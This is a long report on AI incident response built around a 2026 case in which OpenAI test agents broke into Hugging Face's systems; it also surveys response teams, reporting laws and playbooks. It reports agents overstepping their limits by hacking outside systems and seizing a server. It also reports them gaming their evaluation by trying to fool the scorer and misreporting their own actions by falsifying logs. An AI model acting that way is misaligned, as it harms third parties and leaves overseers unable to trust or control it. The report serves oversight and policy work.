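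Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI's three alerts also came at a weekend, but its staff were on call and investigated on 27 June, so weekend cover alone would not have changed their decision.

Hugging Face's post-mortem and OpenAI's report agree on the course of the break-in, though they are not fully independent because OpenAI contributed to the post-mortem. They differ most in what each company could see at the time. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but did not know who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents and their written reasoning but did not know an attack had happened.

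### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face published its disclosure on Thursday 16 July. It said it did not know which model had driven the attack, and it included no host names or account names that a reader could have checked. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also come across the host name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this sequence from a conference talk by OpenAI.

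When OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). According to the later technical report, however, the alert of 19 July concerned the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI learned of the connection to the Hugging Face incident only by talking to Hugging Face. OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role if the agents had left its own systems alone.

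The main intervals, with times in UTC, were:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First alert at OpenAI, 27 June | Agents first obtain Hugging Face's internal data, 11 July | 14 days |
| Evaluations resume, 7 July | Agents first obtain Hugging Face's internal data, 11 July | 4 days |
| Agents first obtain that data, 11 July, 04:38 | Last action Hugging Face recovered, 13 July, 14:14 | About 58 hours |
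| Hugging Face cuts the agents off, 13 July | The companies match their evidence, 20 July | 7 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | The companies match their evidence, 20 July | 4 days |
| Third alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | First runs stopped, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First runs stopped, 19 July | Last known version of the main model's family shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

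### What a coordination centre could have changed

Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions a national CERT or any other coordination centre, so any judgement about what one would have changed is an inference from the chronology.

A centre could have done little about the eleven days in which OpenAI noticed nothing. Only OpenAI could watch what its agents were doing inside its own network, and it could not report what it had not noticed. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate when it already knew what to look for, but the estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

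People at OpenAI saw what the agents were doing in May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but did not recognise how serious it was. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but more than a week later their leaders still did not know about it. The signs were probably harder to interpret because scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking ability.

A centre that collected near-misses from many developers could have told the on-call staff what such behaviour had led to elsewhere. In June 2026, however, it would have had few cases to draw on, and OpenAI would have had to report behaviour that its own staff considered too minor to stop a run. The takeover found on 5 July was a better occasion for outside advice. An analyst told that agents had seized control of a server would probably have asked why they did it and whether two days was long enough to be sure they could not do it again.

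An earlier incident might also have served as a warning to Hugging Face. On 26 May, some of OpenAI's agents used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and created files on its site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, and it is unclear whether anyone there knew about it at the time. If someone had told Hugging Face, it could have searched for other exposed tokens. The agents found 14 such tokens in a public dataset on 10 July and shared them on the message board.

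There is less evidence that anyone recognised the danger and lacked the authority to act. OpenAI does not report that anyone wanted to stop the June run but could not. It has since promised to make clear, in a revised response protocol, who may pause an evaluation, which suggests that this was uncertain before. It is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company. The five and a half hours on 19 July may have been spent investigating, finding someone to decide or stopping the runs, but OpenAI does not give a breakdown. A centre modelled on CERT/CC could have urged OpenAI to stop but would have had no power to force it.

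The strongest case for a centre comes from the week when the two companies investigated the same event separately, much as analysts of the WANK worm had in 1989. If Hugging Face had sent its indicators to a centre on 13 July, and the centre had asked every large AI developer to check them, OpenAI would have recognised the name of its own server. Even if the indicators had gone out only with the 16 July disclosure, the companies could have made the connection about four days sooner.

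Those days would have helped OpenAI, though not Hugging Face, which had already ended the intrusion on its own. OpenAI could have stopped its tests before 19 July, when agents broke further into its research systems, some of them using key material left over from the earlier activity. It could also have begun warning others sooner. By late July it had identified four accounts on four other services that the agents had used in the incident, and it was notifying the services' owners itself.

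This estimate depends on when Hugging Face found the host name. OpenAI's report shows only that Hugging Face had it by 20 July. Hugging Face may also have been reluctant to share its logs, since it saw an advantage in no attacker data having left its systems. But a centre would have needed only a few lines of indicators, not the logs.

A stronger objection is that the two companies were already in contact on 17 July. If Hugging Face had given OpenAI the server's name then, or OpenAI had asked for indicators, they might not have needed a centre. But OpenAI had no particular reason to ask, because it did not suspect itself. A centre would have routinely asked every developer about the indicators, including those with no reason to call.

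A centre could also have helped with the blocked forensic work. If it kept a list of recognised response teams, AI developers could agree in advance to let their models analyse attack logs for those teams. OpenAI did not give Hugging Face access under its programme for trusted security users until after the incident.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on its premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

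At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it provided a broader set of 1,196. The two sets overlapped and contained about 1,300 transcripts in all, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had locked away the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, and they could not question it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

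They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers from Hugging Face. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of finding one another, and that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer that relied on the first explanation might hide its answers better, which would not remove this motive.

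METR also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, which matters to anyone investigating such an incident. The cases it found were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR's transcripts came from a different record.

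The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They still judged that people could not have done the work in time without it.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the outside researchers, mostly about what the agents did and why. The remit excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers therefore did not assess the decisions to let the June run continue or to resume testing on 7 July.

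OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR writes that it marked every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that, while drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. That concern is reasonable when access depends on an invitation, and it is a reason to want some investigators who do not need one.

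The only published assessment of OpenAI's response by someone with inside access is therefore OpenAI's own. The company concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It doesn't specify which, but the alerts of 27 June and 5 July are the obvious candidates. OpenAI is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The report also contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's post-mortem.

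### Similar incidents at other developers

The breach prompted Anthropic to look for cases of its own, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026), a blog post by the security company Delinea. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Its September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed that its Gemini model had entered companies' systems.

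These cases are similar enough that a developer could have learned from the others' reports. Agents in security tests reached the internet when they should not have, then treated real companies as part of the exercise. METR adds that agents in other companies' incidents have also improvised message boards.

There is no public record of a central body that received all these reports. Hugging Face went to the police, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint after OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The SAFE exchange was still a proposal when Anthropic made its last disclosure. The four developers may have shared information through the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel, but that information would not have reached Hugging Face.

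## Who responds to AI incidents now, and who must be told

Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to the police in July 2026. It could also have called a national CERT, as any victim of a break-in can. But no public body had the job of taking a report about an unidentified AI agent and asking every developer whether the agent was theirs, and none has clearly taken on that job since. Several organisations do parts of it, and which one to call depends on whether the caller has found a flaw, suffered a break-in or lost control of a model.

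### The AI team at Carnegie Mellon

The Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, also runs the closest equivalent to a CERT for AI, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). The institute started AISIRT in August 2023 and had it fully running by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team's mandate is to analyse, respond to and research threats and security incidents involving AI.

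The team combines system administrators and network engineers with machine-learning specialists, under a leader who can explain technical findings to the people affected. Like CERT/CC in 1988, it calls in outside experts when it needs them. It has no power over developers. It concentrates on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use, but anyone may report to it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* directs people who discover attacks or flaws to the web form that CERT/CC already used for software.

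The university's accounts of the team's work give no count of cases, so it is hard to tell what the team has handled since. The best-documented cases are the flaws that CERT/CC has coordinated, such as LeftoverLocals and the jailbreaks that worked on eight companies' chatbots. After six months, the team's leaders reported that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that existing security procedures were mature enough to build on. They also found that the complexity of AI systems made it harder to sort reports and trace faults.

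In 2026 the institute helped build a better way for researchers to report AI flaws and incidents. On the FLARE-AI website, anyone can fill in one form and choose who receives it, including developers, government agencies and incident databases, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on eight models no longer has to find a separate address for each one. Reports sent to CERT/CC arrive in VINCE, its shared website for disclosure cases, where its staff and AISIRT review them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the reviewers can then issue CVE numbers and alert every company whose product has the same weakness.

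Coordinated disclosure takes weeks or months, which is too slow for a victim with an intruder in its network. AISIRT's public record shows no case in which it helped stop an AI agent during an attack.

### The American agencies

US government documents from autumn 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that President Trump ordered the executive branch to make the change. Researchers normally reserve the term for a hypothetical machine far more capable than any person. An "SI control incident" in a federal document therefore means an AI control incident, which today's agents can cause.

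The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to include AI in existing government and company incident response plans. It did not call for a new response team. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in response teams' standards, best practices and technical capabilities. Those capabilities include "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a victim's site.

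NIST was still at an early stage ten months later. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (*AI Incident Management*, 2026) proposed sorting incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. They planned separate guidance for each. The July break-in would count as a malfunction, since their examples include an AI system that games its scoring. But stopping it took ordinary network defence, so Hugging Face's responders would have needed the guidance on attacks as well.

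There was also no agreed definition of an AI incident. In February, a slide deck from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) repeated a security group's statement that no authoritative government body had defined one. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA jointly defined the AI control incident. In their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, for example, has caused a control incident but not a cybersecurity incident.

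Each of the three agencies has a different role:

- *NIST* houses the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called CAISI until the change of wording. It writes guidance and tests models with their developers' agreement. It cannot order a developer to do anything.
- *The NSA* opened an AI Security Center in 2023 and now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. Its main concern is military and intelligence networks and the companies that supply them, and NSA (2026) addresses the October guidance to those defenders in particular.
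- *CISA* takes reports of cyber incidents from anyone at any hour. It can issue orders to federal civilian agencies but only advice to private companies, and it has lost much of its staff.

A hospital under attack by an unknown agent should therefore call CISA, though CISA might not be able to do much about the AI side. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in May that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to take part in the government's planning for AI, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, wanted the government to empower it to work with AI developers and others to find and fix the most serious flaws.

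Instead, the president announced a separate task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Semafor's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among its members. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

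Geller reported that the task force is also supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of essential services. Critics noticed CISA's absence at once, and the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force a month later, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). The criticism is fair, but CISA helped write the October guidance, so the government has not excluded it from AI incidents altogether. The more serious gap is that nobody has told CISA to take emergency calls about AI incidents at night, which a group of cabinet members was never likely to do, or given it the staff to take them.

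Members of Congress have proposed other approaches. After OpenAI disclosed its role in July, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at the companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill in November also proposed a review board, for both cyber and AI incidents, and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

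A review board could supply some of what METR's invited investigation lacked, especially a remit that didn't depend on the developer's agreement. But it would start work after the emergency. The Department of Homeland Security had such a board for major cyberattacks until January 2025, when it dismissed the board's members during an investigation.

For now, in practice, a developer can either hire outside help or invite it. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established incident response firms. A developer in OpenAI's position would need both kinds of help, because an incident response firm can find an intruder's accounts and rebuild servers, while METR's researchers read the agents' reasoning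 to learn what the agents had been trying to do.

### Europe, Britain, Japan and China

The European Union's AI Office is the strongest of the foreign bodies. It is part of the European Commission and supervises developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. CERT/CC never had comparable powers. But a company that calls the office for help is also reporting itself to the regulator that can fine it. Victims in Europe still call their national CERT.

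Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests advanced models and studies their risks. It works with developers by agreement and cannot make them report anything. The National Cyber Security Centre takes incident reports around the clock. A British victim of an AI incident would call the centre, which could ask the institute's researchers to help interpret an agent's behaviour.

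Japan divides the work similarly. Its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, brings several ministries and agencies together to produce guidance, while JPCERT/CC remains the place to report an attack. NIST's workshop listed the institute's book on incident response among the few existing resources.

China relies on its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the risks to prepare for, and its cybersecurity standards committee has issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services. Under reporting rules in force since November 2025, companies that run networks in China must tell the authorities about serious cyber incidents within hours. CNCERT, the national response team, does much of the technical work. These arrangements let officials learn of incidents early and give them strong powers to intervene, but they include no routine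 for warning foreign developers or victims about an agent that has crossed the border.

### Reporting duties

The table gives the main duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | Authorities of the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread violations | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
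| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
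| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Largely the same as California | State office for AI oversight | 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators in essential and important sectors | Significant incident | CSIRT or competent authority | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | In force through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital parts | Vulnerability under active attack, or severe incident affecting the product's security | CSIRT and the EU cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | Since 11 September 2026 |
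| US CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours; 24 for a payment | Final rule still pending |
| China, incident reporting measures | Companies that run networks | Cyber incident above a set severity | Cyberspace authorities, among others | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | In force since November 2025 |

If the events of July happened again, Article 73 would not apply, even after the postponement ends. It covers AI systems in uses the EU treats as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring or running a power grid. Those uses do not include a research agent taking a hacking test.

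The code of practice fits much better. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. A developer might still argue that it had no duty to report, because the Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and one of the two models in the attack was an unreleased research model. The exemption makes some sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but these agents got out.

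California's law was already in force in July, but it is doubtful whether the incident met its definition. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or the realisation of a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents created hidden administrator accounts, and METR found that some had falsified records of their actions. A cautious lawyer would report that, but another could argue that small, easily spotted falsifications do not show a higher risk of catastrophe. If the duty applied, OpenAI had to report the incident by 4 August, two weeks after it told the public.

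New York's deadline is shorter and would have fallen on 23 July, but its definitions largely follow California's and would raise the same doubt.

The rules for ordinary cyber incidents would have brought in a response team sooner. If Hugging Face counted as a cloud provider under NIS2, it would have had to send a warning on 14 July, the day after it cut the agents off, and a fuller notice by 16 July. The fuller notice must include any available indicators of compromise, which Hugging Face's public disclosure of 16 July lacked. If Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server by then, a European CSIRT might have had it four days before the companies matched their evidence.

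The Cyber Resilience Act might have produced an even earlier warning. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its package server on 6 July, five days before agents reached Hugging Face's data. The Act's reporting rules, which *CRA Reporting Rules Take Effect* (Coker, 2026) describes as needing significant preparation, now give a company in JFrog's place 24 hours to report a flaw under active attack. The Act defines an active attack as a "malicious actor" using the flaw without the system owner's permission. Its drafters probably never considered whether an agent that nobody instructed is a malicious actor. Even if it is, the report would describe the flaw and might not mention that AI agents had found it.

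The American equivalent would have helped only if it had been in effect and had covered Hugging Face. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. In July 2026, officials expected to finish the rule that puts it into effect by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, and that CISA had meanwhile added more detail about attackers' techniques to its existing form.

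None of these duties clearly covers the alert of 27 June or the server takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July, when a warning could have helped most. Under the October guidance, developers should notify the government of control incidents, but compliance is voluntary. According to SANS's account of the July case, disclosure deadlines and liability are still unsettled.

### Archives that record incidents

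The AI Incident Database, launched by the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor are two well-known collections of AI incidents. Both record events for others to study, but neither sends anyone to help.

Both collections depend mainly on press reports, which probably cover only a small share of incidents, as Croxton, Robusto and colleagues point out in *Message Incoming* (2024). They consider the collections more useful for holding developers publicly accountable than for government analysis. Reliance on the press also makes trends hard to interpret. The OECD's count rose by almost 50 per cent between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), but journalists were also writing more about AI. Incidents in the news that year included private chatbot conversations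 that appeared in search results and an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices.

An archive based on press reports could not have recorded the July 2026 break-in before 16 July, three days after it ended. An archive is still useful to a response team, because an analyst who receives an odd report can look for earlier cases like it. McGregor favors official statistics for a different reason, arguing that without them customers will blame the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one does.

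### Whether reporting rules produce a response

Governments have found it easier to require reports than to build teams that can act on them. The Frontier Model Forum warned NIST's workshop against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for the ability to respond. A company normally sends a report to an authority after the event, while a response requires communication in several directions during it. The forum's member companies would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in this argument, but it is sound. California's law requires its emergency office to receive reports and lets it pass them to other parts of government, but does not require it to warn others at risk.

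In the United States, cyber reporting rules have also multiplied without anyone deciding what the reports are for. Jason Healey, in Lawfare's *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites government figures showing that 22 federal agencies require incident reports, on 13 different forms and through 10 websites, and that only three agencies accept another's form. Healey argues that harmonising these requirements will fail until governments work out which decisions each report should inform, since those decisions determine how soon the report is due and what it must contain.

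Applying Healey's test to the July incident shows that a 15-day deadline is too long for a first notice and too short for a full analysis. Finding out whose agents were in Hugging Face's systems required a few indicators within hours, while METR's researchers took until late August to understand why the agents attacked. The Frontier Model Forum is right that a tight deadline leaves no time for thorough analysis, but a first notice doesn't need any. NIS2 already requires a short warning first and a final report later, and rules for AI developers could do the same.

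The argument for mandatory reporting is that a response team can't respond to incidents it doesn't hear about. CISA's ransomware warnings worked because someone told it about intruders before they locked any files. AI developers have stronger reasons than most victims to keep quiet, since the failure may be in their own product. Four developers voluntarily admitted to break-ins in the summer of 2026. But OpenAI had also seen its agents on the internet in May and taking over a server in July, and it published neither incident until after the attack on Hugging Face had made the news.

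More reports would also mean more work. CyberScoop writes that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. At AusCERT's rate of one new case a day for each technician, a thousand reports in three months would keep at least eleven technicians busy, and a mandate without money to pay them would produce a backlog.

One compromise is to require reports of only the worst cases. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wants mandatory reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary reports of near-misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping rules could burden developers and yield little useful information, and that reports might expose companies to lawsuits.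 Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that learning from reported incidents gives a company evidence that it acted reasonably. Reports could help or hurt a company in court, depending on what it did in response. The July break-in would not have met the Future Society's threshold for a mandatory report, so perhaps the list should also include unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

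### A new centre or the existing teams

In 2024, Croxton and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for a new American institution, a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at NIST, costing $10 million to $25 million a year. Companies, researchers and whistleblowers could confidentially report dangerous capabilities as well as actual harm, and companies that contributed would get earlier or fuller access to the data. They preferred NIST because it does not punish the companies it works with. They also saw no reason to believe that CISA had the expertise to deal with algorithmic discrimination or AI help with biological weapons.

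The proposed hub would follow up credible threats and alert other departments, but it is still closer to an archive than to an emergency desk. Its budget also reflects this, since the upper figure was set with reference to the $73.9 million that Congress gave the CIRCIA programme in one year, before that programme had begun to receive mandatory reports.

Other plans would create a body for sharing warnings, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first such centre for a technology instead of an industry. That could help because banks and hospitals may be using the same flawed model. The US government has also called for a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI finds. An executive order and a security memorandum in June added further assignments. Even people inside government can find it hard to work out who does what, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what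 on AI security in the US government?*.

The main argument for a specialised centre is that responding to AI control incidents requires skills that CERTs lack. Few network engineers have had to interpret agents' written reasoning, as METR's investigators did. Some control incidents also involve no computer break-in. The October guidance gives the examples of an agent that moves physical machinery or makes financial transactions without permission, and a CERT might reasonably refer such cases elsewhere.

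A centre inside a weakened agency would also inherit that agency's weaknesses. If the government will not staff CISA, a new body with its own budget and a popular mission may attract people and money that CISA cannot. DARPA bypassed the existing agencies in 1988 for a similar reason, and CERT/CC opened within weeks.

One argument for extending the existing CERTs is that since 1988 they have handled the kinds of questions that victims of AI incidents need answered. Hugging Face, for example, needed to know who owned a host name and whether stolen credentials still worked. More than 140 countries have national teams, with published addresses and some practice at dealing with each other. A new centre would start without these contacts, and West-Brown and colleagues estimated that a new team needs about a year before organisations reliably report to it. Victims also usually can't tell whether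 an intruder is a person or an AI agent, just as Hugging Face could not tell whose model it was facing. If separate teams handled each kind of attacker, victims would have to classify an incident before reporting it, and two teams might work on the same incident without knowing it, as the analysts of the WANK worm did.

AISIRT's leaders support this view from experience. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, estimated in 2024 that at least 20 per cent of its structure would need to change, which implies that much of what it had borrowed from ordinary response teams was usable. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends using existing institutions for response. The best evidence comes from flaw reporting, where AISIRT and CERT/CC already share one intake and then divide the work. The same arrangement could work for incidents. Victims would call the national CERT they already know, and the CERT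 would bring in AI specialists when an agent seemed to be involved. This would cost less than a separate centre, and victims would not have to decide which to call.

It would not settle who has the power to act. Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers of Auburn University's McCrary Institute argue in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* (2026) that warnings achieve little unless someone has the authority, resources and responsibility to act, and that this matters more than which organisation gets the job. They want designated authorities to be able to suspend dangerous work until independent reviewers have seen the evidence. A CERT should probably not be that authority. Developers would hesitate to call a body that could halt their research, and its on-call staff would be poorly placed to judge whether a halt was justified. A regulator such as the AI Office could hold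 the power and act on the CERT's advice.

Even an extended CERT would need someone to call at each developer. If a national team had received Hugging Face's indicators on 13 July, it would have had to find a person at OpenAI, and at every other large developer, who could search internal records for a host name that night. The October guidance recommends that developers open channels for reports from affected outsiders, but they have no obligation to staff them at weekends.

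## What a playbook for AI incidents contains

A playbook is a written procedure that sets out who does what, and in which order, when a given kind of incident occurs. Suppose a national CERT does get through to an AI developer on a Saturday night. The person who answers may be a junior engineer who has never dealt with an AI control incident and doesn't know whether they may stop an experiment that has been running for a week. A playbook saves time because the developer's staff have already settled such questions during normal working hours.

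### What a playbook settles in advance

A usable playbook fixes at least these points:

- *Triggers*: the observations that start the procedure, such as an agent logging in with a password nobody gave it. "Suspicious behaviour" is a poor trigger because two people can disagree about whether they have seen it.
- *Severity levels*: a short scale, usually tied to who has suffered harm and whether the activity is still spreading. The level determines whom to wake and how much they may switch off.
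- *Decision-makers*: one role for each decision, with a deputy in case the first person doesn't answer.
- *Order of steps*: an engineer who wipes a machine before copying its logs has lost the evidence.
- *Prepared messages*: drafts for customers, victims and authorities that lawyers have already read, with blanks for the facts.
- *Conditions for restarting*: the tests a repair has to pass, and the person who accepts the result.

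The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that writes security guidance, arranges much the same material differently. Each playbook covers the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, how to contain it, how to repair and restore the system, and what to tell people. A separate chart assigns roles for each decision. When a company takes a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, the incident commander (the person in charge of the response) is accountable for the decision, and the communications staff are kept informed. The commander should also consult the company's lawyers, which is sensible during working hours but could delay the response by an hour at night. A company that adopts the chart would do well to let the commander act before consulting them in an emergency.

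### The standard cycle

Playbooks usually follow a cycle that NIST first set out for ordinary computer incidents. The 2012 edition of its guide divided the cycle into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Incidents were fairly rare then, and most ended within a day or two, so a separate team could handle each one and then go back to preparing.

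Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, replaced the four phases in the guide's third revision, known as SP 800-61r3. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so they spread the work over six functions. Three of them go on all the time:

- *Govern*: set the policy and decide who has which powers.
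- *Identify*: know what systems the organisation has and what could go wrong with them.
- *Protect*: put safeguards in place.

The other three make up the response itself:

- *Detect*: find and analyse possible attacks.
- *Respond*: act on them.
- *Recover*: restore what the incident damaged.

Responders should pass on lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for the review at the end.

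The third revision has fewer practical instructions than the second. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of response change too often and vary too much between organisations to fit in one fixed document. They leave each organisation to write its own procedures, and recommend that its policy state which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior managers may keep the largest decisions, such as shutting down a critical service, for themselves. They concede that nobody can write a detailed procedure for every situation, and advise organisations to cover the most common incidents, plus any job that might suddenly become urgent, such as rebuilding the system that checks logins.

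NIST did not write SP 800-61 with AI agents in mind, and it plans to revise the guide again. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's notice about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists an update of the guide and new resources for model developers among the areas for future work.

### The American guidance of October 2026

In the meantime, the US government's advice on AI agents is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The three agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It has ten voluntary practices in five stages:

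| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work, and protect them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
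| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Much of the preparation is ordinary security practice. Developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, run it on machines that they discard afterwards, and restrict its network connections to an approved list. Other steps are specific to agents. Developers should tell the agent plainly where its task ends, keep agents from communicating through unintended channels, and look for places where an agent could copy a model or run one unobserved. They should also expect agents to often find and exploit configuration mistakes.

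The most useful item for a playbook is a "control policy" that pairs defined scenarios with intended responses and uses software to enforce those responses. Part of the playbook would then run automatically. The agencies also want developers to set severity criteria and run drills.

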